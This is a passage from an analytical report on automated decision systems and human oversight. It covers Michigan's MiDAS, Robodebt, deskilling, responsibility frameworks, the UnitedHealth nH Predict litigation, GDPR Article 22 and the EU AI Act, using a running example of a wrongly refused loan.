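| Team A | 585 of 900 | 15 of 100 | £428,150 |
| Team B | 513 of 900 | 87 of 100 | £68,870 |

Both teams catch 60% of errors, but Team A's misses cost more than six times as much. These are only the bank's costs. Wrongly refusing O'Dowd might cost the bank a few hundred pounds in lost interest, but she would still have a leaking roof.

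## What happens when the correcting staff are removed or lose practice?

If Ruth O'Dowd's bank cut its intake clerk's job, misread payslips would go uncorrected from the next morning. If it bought a document reader that almost never failed, the clerk might stay but gradually lose the ability to spot a bad figure. Two government benefit systems show what can happen when human correction is suddenly removed, while the evidence on gradual loss of skill comes mostly from medicine and aviation.

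### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. It applied fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, described the process:

1. The software compared employers' wage reports with what claimants had declared, and flagged discrepancies.
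2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 days on paper.
3. If no answer came, it recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant denied any intention to mislead.
4. It sent notices demanding repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it began intercepting tax refunds. If those didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

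Fraud depends on intent, which the software could not establish. Staff could carry out any of these stages except generating the questionnaire, so only some findings involved a person. Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
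| --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Many accounts give an error rate of 93% for the automatic findings. According to the Associated Press (2017), that figure dates from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases.

The table includes only fraud findings, not the people investigators cleared, so it can't establish that investigators caused the error rate to fall by about half. Suppose the software accuses 100 people, 85 of them wrongly. If investigators received the same cases and kept all 15 correct findings, they would have to clear 73 of the 85 innocent people to reach a 44% error rate. That would be a high proportion for staff who, according to the court, could make their decisions from the same logic trees. The agency may instead have sent investigators a different mix of cases.

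"Staff involvement" could also be minimal. An examiner opened a fraud case against Patti Jo Cahoo, and the software then posted a questionnaire to her online account. She said she never saw it. A year later, because she hadn't replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an employee opened the files, but the system's log shows that the software made the decisions, within seconds and outside office hours. The state's witness still attributed the decisions to an examiner.

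One of the rules was faulty no matter who applied it. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depended on weekly earnings, so the rule spread each quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. If a man earned $650 a week for six weeks and then lost his job, his employer would report $3,900 for the quarter. That averages $300 a week, so he would appear to have hidden earnings in all seven weeks when he had no work.

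The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), shows how much damage this did even where staff had taken part. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 such cases and reversed 6,872 (47.5%). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on averaging wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Without those reversals, the reversal rate would have been about 13%. Some of the people cleared may have worked while claiming benefits, because the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't.

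A consulting firm had advised the agency to spread earnings in this way when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better information. It also advised that an examiner review the software's recommendations and get a manager's approval before departing from them. But the firm wanted to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh. That reluctance may have protected some claimants from a bad rule.

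So the faulty rules would have done harm with or without staff. Removing the staff also removed the chance that someone would ask a claimant what had happened. In most of the cases reversed in the final review, the software had correctly identified an overpayment, but the claimant hadn't intended to defraud anyone.

### Robodebt and the missing pay records

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same kind of arithmetic over longer periods. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' figures for a whole year or for a period of employment. A student might earn $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then claim benefits for the remaining sixteen while earning nothing. Her annual pay of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed income in each of the sixteen fortnights she claimed benefits.

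The government's benefits agency had known about this problem for years, and its compliance officers had a way of dealing with it. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes what changed.

| Task | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting cases | About 20,000 a year | About 20,000 letters a week |
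| Finding fortnightly pay | An officer asked the recipient, then usually the employer | The recipient had to find it and enter it online |
| Averaging annual pay | Only after every other means had failed | Automatic if the recipient didn't supply the figures |

Officers no longer searched for real pay records, a step backed by a legal power to demand them from employers. The department expected 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, about 39 times the old number, and could not have kept that step without a huge increase in staff. Meers and colleagues call the decision to accept averaged figures fundamental to the system's efficiency and scale.

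The extra cases were also weaker. According to the Royal Commission's report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers had previously reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. They had probably found most of the money owed for those years. The new letters went to hundreds of thousands of people whose records looked less suspicious.

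Many recipients could not do the officers' job. The letters asked about income from up to five years earlier, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients had made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to become the normal method. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaged earnings.

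The software had other faults that an officer with a payslip might have noticed. For example, it sometimes failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice.

But a human check alone would not have made the scheme lawful. The Social Security Act required the department to use a person's actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. During 2015 the department ran a manual version, in which staff used the same unlawful method as the later software, raising debts from the tax office's figures when recipients didn't respond.

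The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) says the Royal Commission concluded that the scheme did not follow the income calculation the Act required, often produced inaccurate results, and caused suffering to recipients and their families. The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

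The effects of the unlawful rule are hard to separate from the effects of removing the officers' searches, because those searches had kept averaging rare and, in effect, absorbed most of the rule's error. That may help explain why Meers and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method of calculating debts had not changed and that the debts were accurate on the information available. The calculation tool was the same, but it now received averages where officers had once entered payroll figures. In addition, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during the Ombudsman's investigation.

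In both countries, a reviewer at the end of the process would have helped only if they were allowed to reject the rule's result and had a way to get better evidence. Allegheny's hotline workers could do both, because they were allowed to disregard a wrong score and could open the family's records.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Staff who keep their jobs may still get worse at them. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the periods before and after their centres introduced it.

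The unaided adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma without the software's help, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. A hospital would depend on this unaided detection if the software stopped working.

The adenoma detection rate counts all patients, not just those with adenomas, so it can fall without any change in doctors' skill. Suppose 40% of the patients in the first period had an adenoma. Doctors found one in 28.4% of all patients, so they would have caught 71% of cases. If 40% of the later patients also had one, the catch rate fell to 56%. If only 31.5% of them did, the catch rate stayed at 71%.

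Gan and Gan (2026) make the same general point about the study in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. The study observed doctors at work without controlling their conditions, so it can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, patients or anything else that differed between the two periods. A doctor used to a marker on the screen might look less carefully when it is off, while still knowing what an adenoma looks like. A reminder might be enough to restore that doctor's attention, whereas lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

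### Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In simulator research cited by Gan and Gan, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Long experience may therefore be a poor guide to how well a pilot will fly manually after months of relying on the autopilot. As with colonoscopy, these studies don't prove that automation caused the weaker performance.

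Regulators in aviation and nuclear power require recent practice to counter the fading skills that worried Bainbridge. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job.

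Counting shifts or landings does not measure ability. Reactor operators also take an annual operating test and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary, which gives better evidence that they could cope with a failure. For pilots, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also encouraged airlines in 2013 to include more manual flying in training and normal operations. Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA could not determine how often pilots flew manually.

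### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

An organisation can lose its ability to detect errors without anyone being careless. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find a particular kind of error. They study the organisation's verification capacity, which is its people's ability to detect that error without the checker.

In the model, evidence comes from three sources and adds up: a small baseline that anyone has, human skill (K) and the checker (G). The share of errors caught is

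Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The 1.645 means that people and checker together raise a false alarm on 5% of the sound cases. When the checker fails, G falls to zero.

Because the evidence is cumulative, each extra unit of skill is worth less when the checker already supplies a lot of evidence. The table applies the formula to an organisation that raises its skill from 2 to 3.

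| Checker | Missed per 1,000 errors, skill 2 | Missed per 1,000 errors, skill 3 | Errors saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (G = 0) | 558 | 437 | about 120 |
| Least informative (G = 2.25) | 317 | 242 | about 75 |
| Most informative (G = 16) | 4 | 3 | about 1 |

Keeping that extra skill costs the same in every row. With the best checker, the skill prevents one error in a thousand while the checker works, so a manager who compares costs and benefits will spend less on keeping it.

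Gan and Gan then calculate what such a manager would do over many periods. Skill fades by 15% per period unless staff practise or train, and practice is expensive because staff have to do routine work by hand. The manager minimises the total of maintenance costs and harm from missed errors, knowing that skill will fade and that the checker will sometimes fail. The last four columns below give the percentage of errors caught.

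| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Checker working | Checker first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1 | 50.0 | 69.7 | 74.6 |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3 | 21.5 | 62.6 | 71.5 |

These percentages were calculated from parameters that Gan and Gan chose for illustration, not observed. The three rows describe separate organisations, each of which has adapted to its own checker during a long period without failures, so 75.0% and 21.5% are not one team's results before and after an upgrade. People with no special training would catch 12.6%, so the staff in the last row have kept very little of their advantage over them.

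The gap narrows because that organisation starts to rebuild its skill as soon as the checker fails. Training may take longer to work, however. In a separate example, staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training first helps after four periods. Retraining can't help with decisions made before then, so an organisation that needs a skill level of at least 1 throughout would have to start at about 1.37 (1 ÷ 0.9³).

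Managers have even less reason to preserve skill if someone else is harmed by the errors, as O'Dowd would be by a wrong refusal. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

The model depends on people and the checker supplying separate information about the same error. Some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable, so improving them need not weaken the incentive to keep experts. The model also leaves out automation bias and assumes that the organisation notices when the checker fails. If a document reader began to misread a new payslip format, the bank might not notice for months, and it would not start retraining the clerk until it did.

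### When automation still removes more error

In Gan and Gan's calculation, the organisation with the weakest fallback has the best overall record. When checkers are out of action a fifth of the time on average, it misses 8.8% of all errors, while the organisation with the least informative checker misses 15.0%. During interruptions, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. If their miss rates during and outside interruptions stayed the same, checkers would have to be out of action about 40% of the time before the second organisation had the better overall record.

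In the Claude Code experiment, the screening program blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Replacing the testers' approvals with the program would therefore remove much more error than it added, at least for commands of that kind.

In the earlier example of the five-step loan pipeline, the software introduced errors into 2% of the still-correct applications at each step, and staff reduced the final total to 130 wrong applications in 10,000. If the bank removed all five checks, the software's error rate would have to fall to about 0.26% per step to give the same result. A bank that had never measured the 2%, because its staff kept correcting the errors, might believe the software had already reached that standard.

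Human decisions can also be poor, and restoring staff did not make the Michigan agency's decisions reliable. In the year to September 2016, after the agency had stopped making fraud findings automatically, administrative judges reversed or modified its decision in 41% of appeals. This isn't the error rate for all its decisions, because people may have appealed mainly when they had a good case, and they often brought new evidence to the hearing.

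Averages can obscure a serious risk if errors cluster when the checker is down, as might happen if a software update disables the checker and introduces new errors at the same time. An organisation can protect itself by requiring staff to catch a minimum share of errors when the checker fails. Gan and Gan calculate that, with the most informative checker, a minimum of half raises the total cost of maintenance and harm by about 15%, from 0.70 to 0.81 in the model's units. The organisation with the intermediate checker already meets this minimum, but its total cost is 1.20, so in this example the most informative checker still has the lowest total cost, even with the extra practice included.

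## Who answers for a decision that many steps shaped?

Suppose the intake clerk had been on leave when Ruth O'Dowd's application arrived. Nobody corrects the misread payslip, the scoring model receives a monthly salary of £240, and an analyst glances at the low score and confirms the refusal. Asking who is responsible may mean asking who caused the refusal, who could have prevented it, or who has to explain it to O'Dowd and compensate her, and these questions can have different answers.

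| | Helped to cause the refusal? | Could have prevented it? | Has to answer to O'Dowd? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier of the document reader | Yes, its software misread the payslip | Yes, with a warning about creased scans | Probably not, though perhaps to the bank |
| Manager who arranged no cover | Yes | Yes, if the manager knew what the clerk was catching | Only through the bank |
| Analyst | Yes, by confirming the refusal | Yes, by opening the payslip | Only through the bank |
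| Intake clerk | Only by being away | Not while on leave | No |
| The bank | Yes, through all of them | Yes | Yes |

The bank may have to correct the refusal even if none of its staff are to blame. It may also discipline the analyst, but that would not help O'Dowd or change the document reader.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

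1. Many officials contribute to a government decision, in many different ways.
2. People normally hold someone morally responsible for an outcome only if that person's act or omission helped to cause it, and the person acted neither in excusable ignorance nor under compulsion.
3. In a large organisation, almost every contributor can point to a small part in the outcome, a missing piece of information or an instruction from above.
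4. So it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the outcome.

Thompson rejected two common answers. One is to blame whoever is at the top, but a minister or chief executive often neither ordered the outcome nor could have controlled it. The other is to blame everyone, or the organisation as a whole, which treats the person who objected like the person who pushed the decision through. He preferred to examine each person's contribution and excuses. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known better, and "somebody else would have done it" is no excuse. On this view, O'Dowd's analyst bears some responsibility, because opening the payslip would have taken seconds. That doesn't reduce the manager's responsibility, since two people can both be fully to blame for the same thing.

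Error absorption makes the second premise harder to apply. The document reader misreads creased payslips every week, and O'Dowd was refused only because the clerk was away. The clerk's absence therefore looks like the cause, although the fault was already there. Colleagues who depend on a correction may also treat it as the clerk's duty, even if it was never in the job description. In a later article (2014), Thompson argued for holding particular people responsible for how an organisation is designed. At O'Dowd's bank, that would mean making a named person responsible for knowing which steps work only because a clerk corrects them.

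### The moral crumple zone

People can also be too quick to blame one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who later studied the nurses using Sepsis Watch at Duke, described this in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. She argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

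Elish observes that control over an automated system is spread among designers, managers, software and operators, while people still assign responsibility as if one person were in charge. The operator is the most visible human when something goes wrong and often has formal authority to intervene, but may have had little time, poor information or no practice. If investigators and the public overlook these limits, they blame the failure on someone who could barely have controlled it. She doesn't claim that this has to be deliberate.

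One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew failed to recover control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a later case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American accident investigators found that her distraction had impaired her ability to act in time, and that Uber's system had not done enough to ensure she was supervising the car. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

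An obvious objection is that she shouldn't have been watching television. Professionals get authority, and often good pay and status, partly in exchange for accepting responsibility. When a doctor signs a note, the next doctor can assume that somebody qualified has taken responsibility for it. If doctors could always blame the software, their signatures would mean little and they would have less reason to read the notes. Some doctors in the dictation study signed notes that still contained a transcriptionist's question marks, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't answer for that.

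The objection is strong when the signer could have found the error by doing the job properly, but much weaker otherwise. The lending manager, for example, could not tell from a summary that the credit file belonged to another R. O'Dowd. The manager could refuse to sign without seeing the underlying documents, but an employee who did that with every file might soon be fired. A fair rule would hold signers responsible for what they could have checked with the time and information they had, and their employer responsible for the rest.

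Two cases described earlier show how far practice can depart from such a rule. The Post Office made its sub-postmasters pay for shortfalls they had no way to trace. In Michigan, the state's witness said an examiner had made fraud findings, but according to the log, the software had made them.

### nH Predict: who decided to stop the care?

An American lawsuit depends on whether doctors or software made certain insurance coverage decisions. Medicare is the public health insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide its benefits, and UnitedHealth is the largest of them. After a hospital stay, some patients need daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth does much of this work and uses a program called nH Predict.

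UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing based on sworn statements from its staff, describes the process:

1. nH Predict uses past patients' experience to estimate a new patient's recovery, length of stay and needs after discharge.
2. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, works with the facility and the family. The coordinator uses the estimate to plan the discharge and to help set the date of the next review.
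3. At the review, the coordinator collects the patient's records and can approve further care but can't deny it.
4. If the coordinator can't establish that the care is medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director, who is a physician. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and decides.

At the time of the filing, naviHealth had about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. The company says its medical directors do not rely on nH Predict and that nobody uses it to deny care.

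The plaintiffs dispute this. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongly deny care to elderly patients. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at 91. His family says the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that they then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits the injuries, the denial and that someone appealed on his behalf, but denies any liability.

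In 2023, STAT reported a target to keep stays within 1% of the estimate, which would put pressure on coordinators before a doctor saw the case. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, staff who missed the target risked discipline. A coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week can approve it, but an extra week on a 20-day estimate would exceed the estimate by 35%, so the target would give the coordinator a reason to refer the case to the medical director instead. The director could then decide independently, as the company says, but without the target the coordinator might have approved the extra week.

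The review date could have a similar effect. Suppose an estimate of 17 days leads to a review on day 15, while an estimate of 24 days would have led to one on day 22. A doctor who looks on day 15 may conclude in good faith that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care. The earlier review saved a week of unnecessary care if the doctor is right, but if the doctor is wrong, the estimate helped cause the error even though the doctor never saw it. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the review dates by their own clinical judgement and are not bound by the estimate.

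### What the 90% figure can show

Many accounts of the case say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. If every appeal was decided correctly, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998. As with the Michigan appeals, the denials that people contest may not be typical.

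The newsletter also reports that federal investigators found that about 95% of appeals over denied skilled-nursing stays led to reversals, as did 97% of those where naviHealth had processed the request. This suggests that many patients who gave up could have won. But the two figures are too close to show much about whether nH Predict made the denials worse.

Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, patients appealed about 12% of the 3.2 million requests denied in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. Those appeals overturned at least 300,000 denials, or nearly one in ten. Nobody re-examined the other 88%. The insurers had made patients responsible for finding errors, much as O'Dowd would have to notice that her salary was wrong before anyone at the bank reopened her file.

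### What the court has decided

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that the insurer had broken its contract and its duty of good faith. The insurer's coverage documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and a court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding what care Medicare had to cover. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that other plaintiffs could avoid Medicare's restrictions in the same way if they challenge only whether an insurer's use of AI matched its contract.

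The remaining claims are therefore narrower than those in the headlines. A jury could find that UnitedHealth broke its promise without deciding whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation. Of the three questions about responsibility, the case mainly concerns who has to answer and for what.

Even that requires a lot of evidence about many people. UnitedHealth objected to naming everyone involved in ending coverage, because the list would include thousands of current and former employees. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 9 March 2026) required the company to name them anyway, with some limits on the details. The order deals only with what evidence the company must hand over, and the table shows how little it settles.

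| Point in dispute | What the plaintiffs or the press say | UnitedHealth's position | What the court has done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether nH Predict decides coverage | It replaced medical staff | Physicians decide every denial | Left the question for later and ordered documents on whether the designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions |
| Pressure to follow the estimate | A 1% target, with possible discipline | The estimate is a guide | Ordered records of evaluations, pay and discipline for coordinators and medical directors |
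| The rise in denials | More than doubled after 2019, without proper justification | Denies wrongdoing | Cited a Senate staff report for the rise when ordering evidence, but made no finding on its cause |
| Internal supervision | Relevant to how the company used the program | Irrelevant to a contract claim | Ordered documents from the company's AI Review Board and its members' names |

The court did not require the company to hand over nH Predict's source code, data or rules, so the plaintiffs may learn what managers wanted from the program without being able to test it.

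The two sides also disagree about how to value a broken promise. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) proposes two measures, the extra premium people paid for a kind of review they allegedly didn't get and the loss the breach caused. The premium measure would avoid a medical argument about each patient. UnitedHealth has responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company add this defence on 1 September 2026 (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

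As of early October 2026, Georgetown Law's list of major filings included no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action or whether UnitedHealth broke its contract. Under a timetable from May, the case was due to be ready for trial in December 2027, but in September the court told the parties to propose new dates. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit, and the *Scheduling Order* (2026) in that case allows arguments about class status until April 2027.

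### When a score is already the decision

European law offers another way to deal with a company that says its software only advises. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender could try to avoid this rule by having an employee click to approve the software's decision.

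The EU Court of Justice addressed the problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only a general description, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court went through the three conditions in Article 22:

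1. There must be a decision. The Court gave the word a broad meaning, which can include calculating a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically from her personal data.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

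The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the lender would have to answer for the refusal but often couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, wouldn't have to answer for the refusal.

Article 22 allows a credit bureau in that position to make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the bureau relies on contract or consent, the person has a right to human intervention and to contest the decision. In February 2025, the Court added in a case about the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to a meaningful explanation of how the software used their data. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information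 to an authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly". If O'Dowd's bank were German and bought her score from a bureau, a court would have to look at what its analysts did. An analyst who refuses every low score without opening the file draws strongly on the score, but one who finds the letter about the change of ownership and approves the loan does not, at least in that case. It is harder to judge an analyst who reads every file and still agrees with the score 98% of the time because the score is usually right. From the agreement rate alone, a court couldn't tell this analyst from one who never looks.

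The EDPS recommends a similar approach in practice, though it states that its paper is not a legal interpretation. It says that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated and treat the system as if it were operating by itself. Its example is Durham police in England, who from 2017 used software to assess the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but observers reported that they often followed the score.

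### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, price their life or health insurance, or determine their eligibility for public benefits. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for such stand-alone systems.

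| Article | Whose work it governs | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12, record-keeping | The provider that develops the system | The system must be able to log events automatically, so that others can identify risks and monitor how it works |
| 14, human oversight | Mainly the provider | People must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop it |
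| 26, duties of deployers | The organisation that uses the system | It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need, monitor the system, and keep logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 26 comes closest to addressing Elish's concern. A bank that gives an analyst formal power to override a score, but no time or training to use it, would struggle to show that it had provided the necessary support. The bank would then be at fault along with, or instead of, the analyst.

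But the Act covers O'Dowd's pipeline unevenly. The model that scored her credit would be high-risk. The document reader probably would not be, because the Act exempts certain systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. Its preamble gives the examples of turning unstructured data into structured data and detecting duplicate applications, which are very close to the tasks that went wrong at her first and fourth steps. The bank would have to arrange human oversight of the model that used the £240 figure, but perhaps not of the software that produced it. A court might decide otherwise if the reader and the model formed a single system.

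Article 12 also does not generally require a log of human corrections. It requires the log to show who verified a result only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Software that only follows rules written by people, as in Michigan, falls outside the Act's definition of AI, although the GDPR can still apply to it.

People can claim damages under the GDPR for harm caused by a breach of its rules. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. New EU rules on defective products will cover software placed on the market from December 2026, but they are meant for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help someone who was wrongly refused a loan.

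### State rules on who may deny care

Several American states have chosen a simpler rule and require a clinician to decide before an insurer can refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on recommendations from any other source. California passed a comparable law in 2024, which leaves these decisions to a physician or another qualified professional and requires any AI tool to take account of the patient's medical history and circumstances. Texas went further in 2025 and prohibited reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly".

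These rules give the patient somebody to hold responsible, and they rule out some practices. In a separate lawsuit, patients allege that doctors at the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, it would be hard to call that individual review.

A doctor who spends five minutes on each case is harder to judge. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests a day and has ten medical directors, each working eight hours. Each director has 4.8 minutes per denial if they take no breaks. That may be plenty for a request with the wrong form attached but far too little for one involving a frail patient with several illnesses. Arizona's rule holds the doctor responsible for both decisions, while the insurer chooses how many doctors to employ.

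These laws would not have helped Lokken either, because federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage. The federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers in February 2024 that they may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. Insurers have to reassess the patient's condition first. UnitedHealth says its medical directors do this.

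### Should the law rely on human oversight at all?

All these rules assume that a person near the decision can catch the software's errors. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on algorithms in government. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others stressed that officials keep their discretion, or required "meaningful" human involvement.

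Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the human who supervises it. The law then creates what Elish calls a crumple zone, in which the agency and the vendor get to use the system while the low-level staff who were supposed to catch its errors are blamed for them.

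Green's first objection is too sweeping if it means that people seldom help. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, who used one of the tools Green discusses, often disregarded wrong scores, and transcriptionists removed most of the serious errors from dictated notes. But doctors in the message simulation missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, so legislators can't assume that human review will work. Green's second objection holds even if oversight fails only in some places, because a law that accepts any human reviewer would allow both effective and ineffective oversight.

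He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the reviewer or ban algorithms. He proposes two stages before an agency may use an algorithm for important decisions:

1. The agency explains in writing why the algorithm is suitable. It also provides evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a human doesn't make it acceptable.
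2. The public reviews this justification, and the agency must win democratic approval before it can start.

Under such a rule, Michigan would have had to defend averaging quarterly wages before it sent out a single fraud notice. Lawyers or claimants' groups could have spotted the problem in the written justification instead of finding it case by case. The proposal would be less useful against faults that appear only in operation. A reviewer who read a justification of Allegheny's model would probably not have found the false zeros. An agency also has a stake in what its own evidence shows, and few members of the public may read the report.

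The AI Act contains a weaker version. Public bodies, banks that score borrowers, and insurers that price life or health cover must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe their human oversight before they use certain high-risk systems. They must notify a regulator of the results, but don't have to prove that the oversight works or obtain public approval.

The EDPS shares many of Green's doubts. It warns in its paper that oversight can become a symbolic gesture, that it cannot justify deploying a defective system, and that organisations shouldn't use it to deflect accountability. But the EDPS focuses on improving the reviewer's position, using four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role.

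A Polish example in the paper shows why giving people the means to override software isn't enough. From 2014 to 2019, employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but often lacked the freedom to do so in practice. They had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to make changes, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

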